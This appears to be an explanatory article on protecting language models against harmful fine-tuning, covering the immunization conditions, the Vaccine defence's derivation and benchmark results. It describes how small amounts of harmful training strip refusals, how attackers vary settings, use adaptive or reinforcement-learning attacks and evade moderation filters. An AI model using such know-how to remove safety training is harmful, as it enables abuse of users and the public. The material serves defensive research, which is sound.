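# Training language models before release to resist later harmful fine-tuning

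## How a hosted model is aligned, fine-tuned and made unsafe

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests. It became a research subject in October 2023, when several groups showed that a small amount of it undoes the refusals a developer has built into a model. One group needed only 100 examples, according to the survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Researchers were already proposing defences by that autumn. In some defences, which researchers call immunization, the developer alters the safety training itself, before the model is trained on any outside data, so that later harmful training is less effective or requires more resources.

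The problem is most immediate for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example prompts with the answers it wants, and the company trains its model on them and runs the customized model on its own servers. Because any harmful answers come from the company's servers, the company may be liable for them.

Research papers usually give OpenAI as the example of such a provider, but OpenAI is now ending its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and customized models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. The defences do not depend on that service. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) apply their defence both to hosted fine-tuning and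 to models whose weights anyone can download.

### Two rounds of training

A provider starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text from a very large corpus but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model on alignment data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. The provider does this once, then runs a user fine-tuning stage for each customer, training the aligned model on the data that customer uploads.

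Both stages use the same machinery. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the desired answer, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

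Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A very small learning rate wastes computation, and a very large one can overshoot and make the loss worse. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. A customer dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 10 takes 100 steps per epoch, or 2,000 steps over 20 epochs. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses these settings by default to simulate a customer.

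Supervised fine-tuning uses gradient descent to train a model on prompts paired with written answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers. Providers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on people's preferences between answers, but most work on defences has focused on supervised fine-tuning.

Nearly all of these experiments also save memory with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adaptor. For each large weight matrix, the adaptor holds two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adaptor for it has 65,536. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) trains one adaptor on the alignment data, merges it into the model, and then trains a new one on the customer's data.

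Huang and colleagues give two reasons in their survey why providers usually do not repeat the safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job. Alignment datasets are large, so repeating the training for every request would be expensive. The extra training could also undo some of what the model learned from the customer's data.

### What the harmful examples do

Gradient descent works on harmful data as it does on any other data. When a batch contains a harmful prompt with a compliant answer, the training step lowers the harmful loss, which is the model's prediction error on such pairs. In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues trained an aligned Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023, on only harmful data. The loss fell on those examples and also on harmful examples the model had never seen, which is why a few bad examples can cause a general problem.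 Training instead on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, slightly raised the harmful loss.

Real uploads would probably mix harmful and harmless examples, and researchers call the harmful share of the dataset the harmful ratio, $p$. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B, with no special defence, on 1,000 examples that combined SST2 film reviews with harmful data. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of harmful test prompts when $p$ was zero, 21.9% when it was 5%, 33.7% at 10% and 61.7% at 20%. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 91.7% and 93.1% at every ratio above zero, so a provider that checked only the customer's task would not have noticed the loss of safety. The danger also depends on the size of the dataset. With $p$ fixed at 10%, training on 500 examples produced 13.6% unsafe answers and training on 2,500 produced 75.3%,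 because the larger set contained five times as many harmful examples and took five times as many steps.

Researchers disagree about whether harmless data alone can do similar damage. Several groups have found that it can, but Huang and colleagues conclude from the Vaccine experiments that this depends on the model and the dataset.

### The threat model

In the threat model for the hosted setting, the customer controls the uploaded data and the provider controls the training, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, though real services have let customers choose some training settings. The customer need not be malicious. Huang and colleagues think it is more common for a customer to gather data from its own operations and fail to screen it, but they also describe a customer who poisons a model on purpose to blame the provider for its output.

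The provider cannot cleanly separate the harmful examples from the rest. In the survey, a moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful data and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless data. For an upload of 1,000 examples with 100 harmful ones, those rates would let about eight harmful examples through and remove about 33 harmless ones, cutting the harmful ratio from 10% to just under 1%. The strict assumption that the two kinds of data are inseparable is therefore more pessimistic than this evidence supports, at least when the customer is careless rather than malicious. Attackers have since built harmful datasets to pass such filters, and against them the assumption looks more reasonable.

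The other constraint is that the provider must prepare for data it has not seen, because no customer has uploaded anything at the alignment stage. The provider has alignment data, and many methods also give it harmful data (harmful prompts paired with compliant answers) to simulate an attack. The examples in the simulated attack must differ from those in the real one, or the test means little. In the Booster experiments they differ but come from the same distribution, so the provider in these experiments knows more about its attacker than a real provider might.

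### Why defend at this stage

Defences can also act during user fine-tuning or after it. During fine-tuning, a provider can filter the customer's data, mix safety examples into it, or limit how far the weights move from their aligned values. Afterwards, it can try to repair the model, for instance by removing the weights that seem to cause the harmful behaviour. At these stages the provider can inspect the customer's data or the damaged model, which it can't do when applying a defence during alignment.

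The main advantage for the provider is that the extra computation is needed only once, during alignment. Huang and colleagues timed several methods on Llama2-7B. Plain alignment took 0.54 hours, Vaccine 1.06, Booster 1.86 and Representation Noising 2.69, and the customer's job afterwards took 0.10 hours in every case. Spread over thousands of customers, an extra hour or two is negligible. However, the advantage over defences that act during user fine-tuning is smaller than this suggests. Lisa, one such defence, also took 0.10 hours per job in these tests, and its recurring overhead was about 5 gigabytes of additional memory.

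The better argument for defending a model before release may be that the defence is in the weights, so it can still have some effect after the developer publishes them and loses all control over later training. Defences at other stages are still useful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning and found that defences from one phase rarely generalized to attacks from another.

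### Two measurements

Researchers judge a defence by two numbers, both of which they take after the customer's training is over.

The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier marks unsafe, so lower is better. In the Vaccine and Booster experiments, the prompts come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of 333,963 question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers marked safe or unsafe. The classifier is the moderation model that the BeaverTails team trained. The score is a proxy for resistance, one of four conditions that researchers set for calling a model immunized.

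Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's legitimate task, and how researchers measure it depends on the task. For SST2, the model must output the correct label. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only the final number has to be correct. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, so "accuracy" here means the share of comparisons the model won.

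A low harmful score does not always mean a model is safe. In the Vaccine experiments, a Llama2-7B with no safety training scored 34.2 after training on clean SST2 data, while the safety-trained version scored 48.6. The model without safety training scored lower because it had learned from SST2 to give single-word answers. When asked about making counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the classifier labelled harmless. The safety-trained model had learned from its alignment data to write full answers, and some of those were harmful.

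### Why scores from different papers do not compare

That figure of 48.6 is also odd because the Booster experiments found 1.3 using the same classifier. Both scores are for a plainly aligned Llama2-7B after 20 epochs on 1,000 clean SST2 examples at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the two papers share a lead author. The experiments differ mostly in how the researchers aligned the model beforehand.

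| | Huang and colleagues, *Vaccine* | Huang and colleagues, *Booster* |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in the alignment data | BeaverTails answers marked safe | Refusals written by Llama2-7B-chat |
| Alignment examples | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 32 |
| Alignment learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Alignment epochs | 50 | 20 |
| Batch size | 5 | 10 |
| Test prompts | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful score, clean customer data | 48.6 | 1.3 |
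| Harmful score, p = 20% | 60.0 | 61.7 |

The safe answers are the most likely cause. An answer that a crowdworker marked safe may be a mild reply to a nasty question rather than a refusal. Domenic Rosati, Jan Wehner and colleagues needed a refusal for every harmful question when they developed *Representation Noising* (2024). They generated the replies with Llama2-7B-chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the model, and checked them with a harmfulness classifier. The Booster experiments use this dataset. A model trained on 5,000 consistent refusals will plausibly refuse more often than a model trained on 2,000 assorted safe replies.

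Other results in the Vaccine paper suggest the same thing. EWC, a comparison method that holds the weights close to their aligned values during the customer's training, had a harmful score of 50.6 at every harmful ratio from zero to 20%. The aligned model was therefore probably giving unsafe answers to about half of the test prompts before it was trained on any customer data. Still, neither paper changed one setting at a time, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the rank, the learning rate or the other settings.

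The bottom row of the table is useful for comparing improvements instead of raw scores. At a harmful ratio of 20%, the two baselines are less than two points apart, but harmful data added about 11 points in one setup and 60 in the other. A defence that lowers the score by ten points therefore removes nearly all of the increase in the first setup and about a sixth of it in the second. A harmful score is useful mainly when compared with that of the undefended model from the same experiment.

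These two papers at least use the same classifier. Other researchers have asked GPT-4 to grade harmfulness on a five-point scale or searched the answers for set phrases. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduced a method called SEAM, pairs GPT-4o's refusals with a score based on the classifier's raw numerical outputs (logits) instead of counting unsafe answers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses three epochs of alignment, a harm score that counts keywords, and ten test prompts, so one changed answer moves its refusal rate by ten percentage points.

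## Four conditions for calling a model immunized

A harmful score measures the result of one attack. It doesn't establish how low the score should be, how much harmful training the model should withstand, or whether the model is still useful. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024), who later developed Representation Noising, proposed four conditions to address these questions and call a model immunized when it meets them. They feared that researchers would otherwise present a defence as effective when it had ruined the model or did not work on unseen attack data.

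### An attacker with a budget

The proposal assumes that the attacker has plenty of harmful data but a limited training budget, too small to train a language model from scratch. Someone who downloads the weights can change anything about the training, while a customer of a hosted service pays the provider for each job. In both cases more training costs more, and a defence works if it raises the cost of the attack above the attacker's budget.

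Rosati and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers spent less than $200 to bring the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models close to zero. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of training steps, a defence that makes the attack take ten times as many steps raises the cost to about $2,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but probably not a company or a criminal group.

The group's two 2024 papers use $f$ and $g$ in opposite senses, so the formulas here use $h$ for a measure of harmfulness and $c$ for a measure of capability. As before, $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ training steps. An asterisk marks the immunized model, so $w_0^*$ is that model at release and $w_0$ is the same model without the defence. The threshold $\phi$ is the highest harmfulness the defender will accept.

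### Resistance

A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness never passes the threshold, however long the attacker trains it on harmful data $D_{\text{harm}}$:

$$h(w_t^*, D_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

With weak resistance, the model does eventually become too harmful, and the defender tries to delay the step $\tau$ at which this happens:

$$\tau(w^*) = \min\{t : h(w_t^*, D_{\text{harm}}) > \phi\}$$

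The defender looks for weights that make $\tau$ as large as possible. The defence holds against an attacker limited to $T$ steps if $\tau(w^*) > T$. This may be enough for a hosted service, where the provider can fix the number of steps.

Both versions assume that the model starts below the threshold. *Representation Noising* also considered training on malicious code, but its starting models did not refuse to write it, so there was no safe behaviour to protect.

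### Stability, generalization and trainability

Stability means that the defence leaves the model's existing abilities roughly as they were. The defender compares the two models on a reference dataset $D_{\text{ref}}$, such as a standard benchmark, before any attack:

$$c(w_0^*, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx c(w_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

Generalization means that resistance extends to harmful data the defender did not have. If the defender builds $w^*$ using only the dataset $D_{\text{def}}$, the model must also resist training on a separate dataset $D_{\text{att}}$:

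$$D_{\text{def}} \cap D_{\text{att}} = \emptyset, \qquad h(w_t^*, D_{\text{att}}) \le \phi$$

Strong resistance requires the inequality to hold at every step, while weak resistance requires it only up to step $T$. Generalization is in-domain if the defender's and attacker's datasets contain the same kind of material, such as different samples of toxic text. It is cross-domain if the material differs, for example if the defender prepared with toxic text and the attacker trains on answers to harmful questions.

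Trainability means that the immunized model can still learn a harmless task $D_{\text{ok}}$ about as well and as quickly as the original:

$$c(w_{t_1}^*, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx c(w_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ count the steps of harmless training that each model needs, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe an undefended model and three defended versions of it, with a threshold of 10.

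| | Undefended | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score at release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 100 steps of harmful training | 40 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After 500 steps | 75 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| After 2,000 steps | 78 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| After 10,000 steps | 78 | 5 | 76 | 0 |
| Harmful score after 500 steps on a different type of harm | 74 | 5 | 41 | 0 |
| General knowledge test at release (% correct) | 46 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
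| Accuracy on a new harmless task before training (%) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy on that task after 500 steps of training on it (%) | 83 | 82 | 80 | 10 |

Model A behaves as a strongly resistant model would. Its score levels off at 5, and it also meets the other three conditions. However, no experiment can show that the score would stay there forever, and Rosati and colleagues think establishing strong resistance will require a theoretical proof.

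Model B is weakly resistant. It crosses the threshold between step 500 and step 2,000, so it would stop an attacker who can run only 500 steps but not one who can run 2,000. Its resistance also fails to generalize, since 500 steps on a different type of harm take its score to 41. A defender who tested only the familiar type would have overestimated how many steps an attack needs.

Model C has the best harmful scores in the table, and it is stable because it works normally at release. But any further training breaks it, which only the last row shows. After harmful training it produces gibberish, which the classifier marks as safe.

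Rosati and colleagues produced something close to Model C when illustrating how to measure the four conditions, though they did not recommend it as a defence. They trained Llama2-7B-chat to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, then attacked it with 75 steps of harmful training. GPT-4 rated its answers 1.22 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, the same as the original model's rating before any attack. But by step 50 the model answered a harmful question with a string of disconnected words, and it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured descriptions. The resistance also failed at higher learning rates.

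The example also shows that the formulas don't require a model to work after harmful training, because they test stability only at step zero. Yet the group prefers the word "immunization" to "self-destruction" partly because some defenders may need a model that still works after such training. For instance, a customer of a hosted service who accidentally uploads a few harmful examples would want a safe model back, and a provider that returned a broken one would probably have to refund the job.

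### Who decides what is too harmful

The defender chooses both the measure of harm and the threshold. Rosati and colleagues recommend measures that other researchers have validated for the specific type of harm, such as a toxicity classifier for toxic text, over general-purpose ones. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harm and that a definition can protect some groups at the expense of others. A model is therefore immunized only relative to a particular measure, threshold and set of attack data, and two providers could reasonably disagree about whether the same model is immunized.

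The suggested threshold, $\phi$, is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. This is very strict. In the invented example, it would set $\phi$ at 2, so Model A would fail within 100 steps and only Model C would pass. A model defended with Representation Noising would also fail, because its average harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.08 and 0.13 in the main attacks, though this was far below the undefended model's 0.47 to 0.74.

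Rosati and colleagues also describe a looser standard, under which the defended model need only be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. Model B would meet it even after 10,000 steps, with a score of 76 against the undefended model's 78. They do not think this should count as a defence, though it could serve as an early research goal on difficult datasets. A sensible threshold lies between the two standards, perhaps at the original model's score plus a margin for measurement error. In practice, they expect researchers to compete on how low they can keep the harmfulness.

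### Why trainability is optional

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional because a model that can't learn anything new still resists harmful fine-tuning. They include it because fine-tuning is useful in business and research. If a defence blocked harmless training too, many well-meaning people would want to undo it, and attackers could then use their methods.

Whether a developer can give up trainability depends on how it offers the model. A company that publishes weights might accept an untrainable model if the model were especially dangerous, since people could still use it as released. But an untrainable model is useless for a fine-tuning service, and a company willing to give up harmless training could close the service instead.

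Some later work drops the condition on purpose. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, define resistance as the number of steps that harmful training takes, but their method, SpecDef, slows training on all data. They count the model's collapse during an attack as a success for the defender. In effect, they are trying to produce Model C.

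### Can a model resist harmful training and still learn?

Resistance and trainability can conflict if the harmful task and the harmless one rely on the same skills. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this conflict in a simple case, where the attacker trains a linear classifier on top of fixed features that the defender has chosen. Gradient descent tends to be slow when the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, is large. The defender therefore wants a large condition number for the harmful task and a small one for the harmless task.

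Both condition numbers depend on the same features, and how far the defender can separate them depends on how differently the harmful and harmless inputs vary. With the squared-error loss that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the answers the classifier should learn don't affect either number. If the two sets of inputs vary in exactly the same way, the condition numbers are equal, and the defender can't raise one without raising the other.

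Language models are not linear, so this does not prove that the same limit applies to them, but it suggests that problems may arise when harmful and legitimate fine-tuning use similar data. For example, a bank that trains a model to explain why an email is fraudulent would use much of the same text as a criminal who trains one to write such emails.

Existing tests of trainability mostly avoid such cases. Rosati and colleagues recommend tasks that the model does badly before training, so that learning is easy to see, and suggest a benchmark for generating structured text. They followed this advice when testing Representation Noising and found the model could still learn five such tasks. But these tasks involve subjects like video games and the weather, which have little in common with the harmful questions in BeaverTails. A defence could pass all five tests and still make the model hard for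 a security company to train on reports of software flaws.

### What a good test includes

Weak resistance is a claim about how much training an attack requires, so the result depends on how hard the tester tries to break the defence. Rosati and colleagues ask researchers to vary at least the learning rate and the amount of harmful training. The learning rates should range from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to damage its general abilities, and the training should extend to a large dataset and many epochs. A defence that works at only some of these settings gives little protection against an attacker who can choose among them.

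They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are attacks by someone who knows how the defence works. For example, if a defence relies on the attacker using ordinary gradient descent, researchers should try Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. The 2026 work on SpecDef shows why testing a standard list of alternative optimizers is not enough. Three optimizers that use curvature did not overcome the defence at high enough settings, but the researchers then designed an attack specifically for SpecDef that restored fast training, though it made the model larger.

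For stability, the group prefers standard capability benchmarks to indirect measures such as how well the model predicts ordinary text. They also want checks that the defence has not made the model more biased or easier to trick with clever prompts. For generalization, they suggest leaving one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's data and then attacking the model with data from that category. They first described this as a test of cross-domain generalization. When they used it to test Representation Noising, they more accurately described the attacks as in-distribution, because all the categories came from BeaverTails.

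*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this advice into software. For each pair of model and attack, its main experiments search through 40 combinations of settings and report the most harmful result. Unlike the 2024 conditions, it counts an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test falls by no more than 10%. Without this rule, the search could select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to help anyone. In one case, the search for maximum harmfulness cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 59% to 18%.

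### How later work has changed the conditions

Most later definitions keep resistance and stability and treat trainability as a requirement. The Representation Noising paper already dropped the word "optional" and the distinction between strong and weak resistance, and required only that the defender maximize the number of steps before the harm threshold. Zheng and colleagues' definition has no harm threshold. It requires that the condition number be much larger than before for the harmful task and no larger for the harmless task, and that the model perform well on the original task. This makes the definition easy to calculate, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that a large condition number does not guarantee slow training. The measure can therefore improve while the model remains easy to attack.

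The generalization condition has changed the most. The 2024 version covers only differences in data, but an attacker can also change the training method or modify the weights before training starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, 2026) therefore require a model to withstand any feasible method of harmful training. They found that protection often weakened substantially when the attack differed from the one the defender had simulated. Their broader condition better describes what a developer needs when it publishes weights, but it's much harder to test because nobody can list every feasible method.

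Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, offer a more practical version. The defender names a family of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, and the model is only as resistant as the fastest of them allows:

$$\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(w^*) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(w^*; a)$$

In their version, an attack succeeds when the harmful loss falls to a chosen level, so the definition no longer needs a separate measure of harm. A claim about the attacker's total effort must also include any work done on the weights before training, because that work can change how long training takes. In one experiment, they rescaled some of a model's weights without changing its outputs, and the model then took 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions about dangerous biology. The number of steps therefore depends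 partly on how the weights are scaled, which weakens any claim of resistance based on a single attack.

### Attacks that the conditions leave out

The 2024 proposal covers only supervised fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues leave direct editing of a model's weights and reinforcement learning to future work.

The formulas describe training on pairs of prompts and answers, so they do not cover reinforcement learning, an omission that now looks serious. In harmful reinforcement learning, the attacker rewards the model for harmful answers it generates itself, so the attacker needs harmful prompts but no example answers. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Buncher* that defences built for supervised attacks gave little protection against it. Representation Noising reduced the harmful score by 2.7% and CTRAP, a later method, by 10.1%, compared with 52.4% for their own defence, which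 they designed for reinforcement learning. The attack also damaged the model's general abilities less than supervised training did, so the 10% rule in TamperBench would exclude fewer of its results. *Bait* (2026) cites four other recent studies that found harmful reinforcement learning more destructive than harmful supervised training.

Developers have been slower than researchers to adopt tests of this kind. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI used reinforcement learning in those tests, according to Feng and colleagues.

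## Vaccine: alignment that tolerates shifts in internal activations

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine in early 2024 after measuring what harmful fine-tuning does inside a model. It was one of the first defences designed specifically for harmful fine-tuning, and it is still a standard baseline. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November 2026, includes it for comparison. Vaccine needs only alignment data, so the provider does not have to collect harmful answers or simulate a customer's training.

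### Embedding drift

A language model processes text in layers (Llama2-7B has 32). Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or embeddings, and passes them to the next layer. Huang and colleagues ran the same alignment data through a model before and after the customer's training and measured the distance between the two sets of activations, which they call embedding drift.

Drift follows directly from changes in the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to that matrix. The output then changes from $Wx$ to

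$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

and the drift is $\Delta W x$. Harmless training causes some drift too, since it also changes the weights.

In an aligned Llama2-7B, drift and the model's loss on the alignment data both grew as the harmful ratio rose. The higher loss means that the model was forgetting the safe answers it had learned. The two also began to climb at roughly the same time, drift at about step 1,000 of the customer's training and the alignment loss at about step 1,500.

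### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

These measurements show that drift accompanies the loss of safety, but not that drift causes it. More harmful data changes many things in a model at once, and drift could be a side effect. Huang and colleagues call drift the cause in their introduction, but only conjecture this where they present the data. In a later survey, they wrote that it was still unclear whether all harmful fine-tuning leads to drift.

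In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by training a model on harmful examples while limiting its drift. Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Ordinary training on a harmless task produced more drift than that. The amount of drift is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is still safe.

The direction of the drift may matter more than its size. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages safety when it moves harmful prompts out of the region of activations that leads to refusals. The method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly restrains only the features that best predict a refusal and lets the rest of the model change. Measuring only the total distance can also miss important changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026)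 used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features such as computer code, and found that fine-tuning barely disturbed the activations as a whole but substantially changed the features.

This evidence counts more against total drift as an explanation than against Vaccine. During alignment, Vaccine searches for the shift in activations that would most damage the safe answers and trains the model to give those answers despite it. It does not limit drift during the customer's later training.

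### Deriving the method

Let $\epsilon_l$ be an artificial shift that the provider adds to the activations $e_l$ of layer $l$, and let $\epsilon$ stand for the shifts in all the layers together. The alignment data has $N$ pairs of a harmful prompt $x_i$ and a safe answer $y_i$. Vaccine tries to solve

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(w, \epsilon; x_i, y_i)$$

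The inner part looks for the shift of total length at most $\rho$ that most increases the loss on the safe answers. The outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that shift.

Finding the exact worst shift would be expensive, because a change in one layer affects every layer after it. Huang and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current activations:

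$$L(w, \epsilon) \approx L(w, 0) + \sum_l \epsilon_l^{\top} g_l, \qquad g_l = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_l}$$

Here $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer $l$. Only the sum depends on the shift, so the worst shift is the one that makes the sum largest. If $g$ is the list of all the layers' gradients joined together, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a limit on the sum:

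$$\epsilon^{\top} g \le \|\epsilon\| \, \|g\| \le \rho \, \|g\|$$

The sum reaches this limit when $\epsilon$ points in the same direction as $g$ and has length $\rho$. This gives a formula for the worst shift in each layer:

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\|g\|}$$

The denominator includes the gradients from every layer, so a single limit applies to the combined shift across layers. A layer whose gradient is twice as large as another's gets twice the shift.

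Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run a batch of alignment data forward and backward through the model to get the gradients $g_l$.
2. Calculate the shifts $\epsilon_l^*$.
3. Run the same batch again with the shifts added to the layers' outputs, and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient and discard the shifts.

The finished model contains no artificial shifts, and the customer's training then runs as usual.

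Vaccine closely resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general training technique from 2020. SAM adds a small worst-case change to the weights, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low throughout the neighbourhood of the weights, because these tend to work better on new data. Like Vaccine, SAM needs two passes per step, and its formula for the worst-case change has the same form, with the gradient taken over the weights. Vaccine shifts the activations instead, to prepare the model for later training.

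Latent adversarial training, which another group developed at about the same time, addresses the same min-max problem. It searches for the worst shift in several small steps, where Vaccine takes one. Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to remove harmful behaviour after an attack, while Vaccine acts beforehand. They left open whether the more careful search is worth the extra computation.

### A two-dimensional example

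The numbers here are invented. Suppose a layer has just two activations, $e = (2, 1)$, and the model's preference for a safe answer over a harmful one is

$$m = 0.6 e_1 + 0.8 e_2 = 2$$

The model answers safely when $m$ is positive. With the standard logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where the $e$ in the exponent is the usual constant 2.718, the loss is 0.127. The gradient with respect to the two activations is $(-0.072, -0.095)$, which has length 0.119. If $\rho = 1$, the formula gives

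$$\epsilon^* = \frac{(-0.072, -0.095)}{0.119} \approx (-0.6, -0.8)$$

The shifted activations are $(1.4, 0.2)$. The preference for the safe answer falls to 1, and the loss rises by 0.186 to 0.313. The straight-line approximation predicted a rise of only 0.119, but it gave the right direction.

Other shifts of the same length do less damage. A shift of $(-1, 0)$ gives a preference of 1.4 and a loss of 0.220. A shift of $(0.8, -0.6)$ leaves the preference at exactly 2, as would a shift a hundred times as long in that direction. A large drift can therefore be harmless while a smaller one in another direction makes a model unsafe.

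In the example, the loss at the original point falls at a rate of 0.119 as the preference for the safe answer increases. In the second pass, at the shifted point, the rate is 0.269, so the training step pushes toward that answer more than twice as hard. Vaccine therefore keeps strengthening an answer until it is also reliable under the shift, whereas ordinary alignment largely stops once the model gives the answer reliably.

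### What the 2024 experiments found

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with and without Vaccine, then fine-tuned each version on 1,000 examples that mixed SST2 film reviews with harmful data. They used a low learning rate for fine-tuning because higher rates made the harmful data more damaging without improving accuracy.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, ordinary alignment | Accuracy, Vaccine |
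|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Average | 53.2 | 46.4 | 94.4 | 93.4 |

Vaccine lowered the average harmful score by about seven points and reduced accuracy by one point. However, most of that safety advantage was already present when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before any customer training and stayed near that score up to a harmful ratio of 5%. As the ratio increased from 0 to 20%, its score rose by 14.2 points, compared with 11.4 for ordinary alignment. In this experiment, Vaccine produced a somewhat safer starting model and protected it against small amounts of harmful data, but not against large amounts. Huang and colleagues argue that providers could catch heavily poisoned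 datasets by screening them.

Vaccine's benefit varied with the customer's task. With 5% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to 54.0 on AlpacaEval, but only from 68.4 to 65.0 on GSM8K, where the customer's dataset was larger and training ran for more epochs.

The size of the shift, $\rho$, controls a trade between safety and accuracy.

| $\rho$ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Alignment loss after the customer's training |
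|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0437 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 | 0.0089 |

The first two rows are a problem for the theory behind Vaccine. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the final loss on the alignment data by more than 80%, but the harmful score did not change. A model can evidently fit its alignment data well and still comply with harmful prompts that were not in its training data.

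The direction of the shift mattered. When Huang and colleagues replaced the calculated shift with random noise, mild noise left the harmful score at 56.4. Stronger noise lowered it to 16.6, but accuracy on the film reviews fell to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing between the two labels. No level of noise beat the calculated shift on both measures.

The two passes roughly double the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama2-7B, and add about 0.1 gigabytes of memory. Most of the extra time may be unnecessary. Calculating and applying the shift only once every 100 steps took 2% longer than ordinary alignment. It gave a harmful score of 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for ordinary alignment.

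The same test raises doubts about how precise these scores are. Alignment takes 20,000 steps by default, so applying the shift once every 10,000 steps means applying it about twice. That still gave a score of 53.2, six points better than ordinary alignment. Two steps in 20,000 are unlikely to have done so much. More likely, scores vary by several points between runs, and the paper gives no error bars. The number of LoRA adaptors also mattered about as much as Vaccine itself. With one adaptor for both stages instead of two, Vaccine scored 55.2 on SST2, about the same as ordinary alignment with two.

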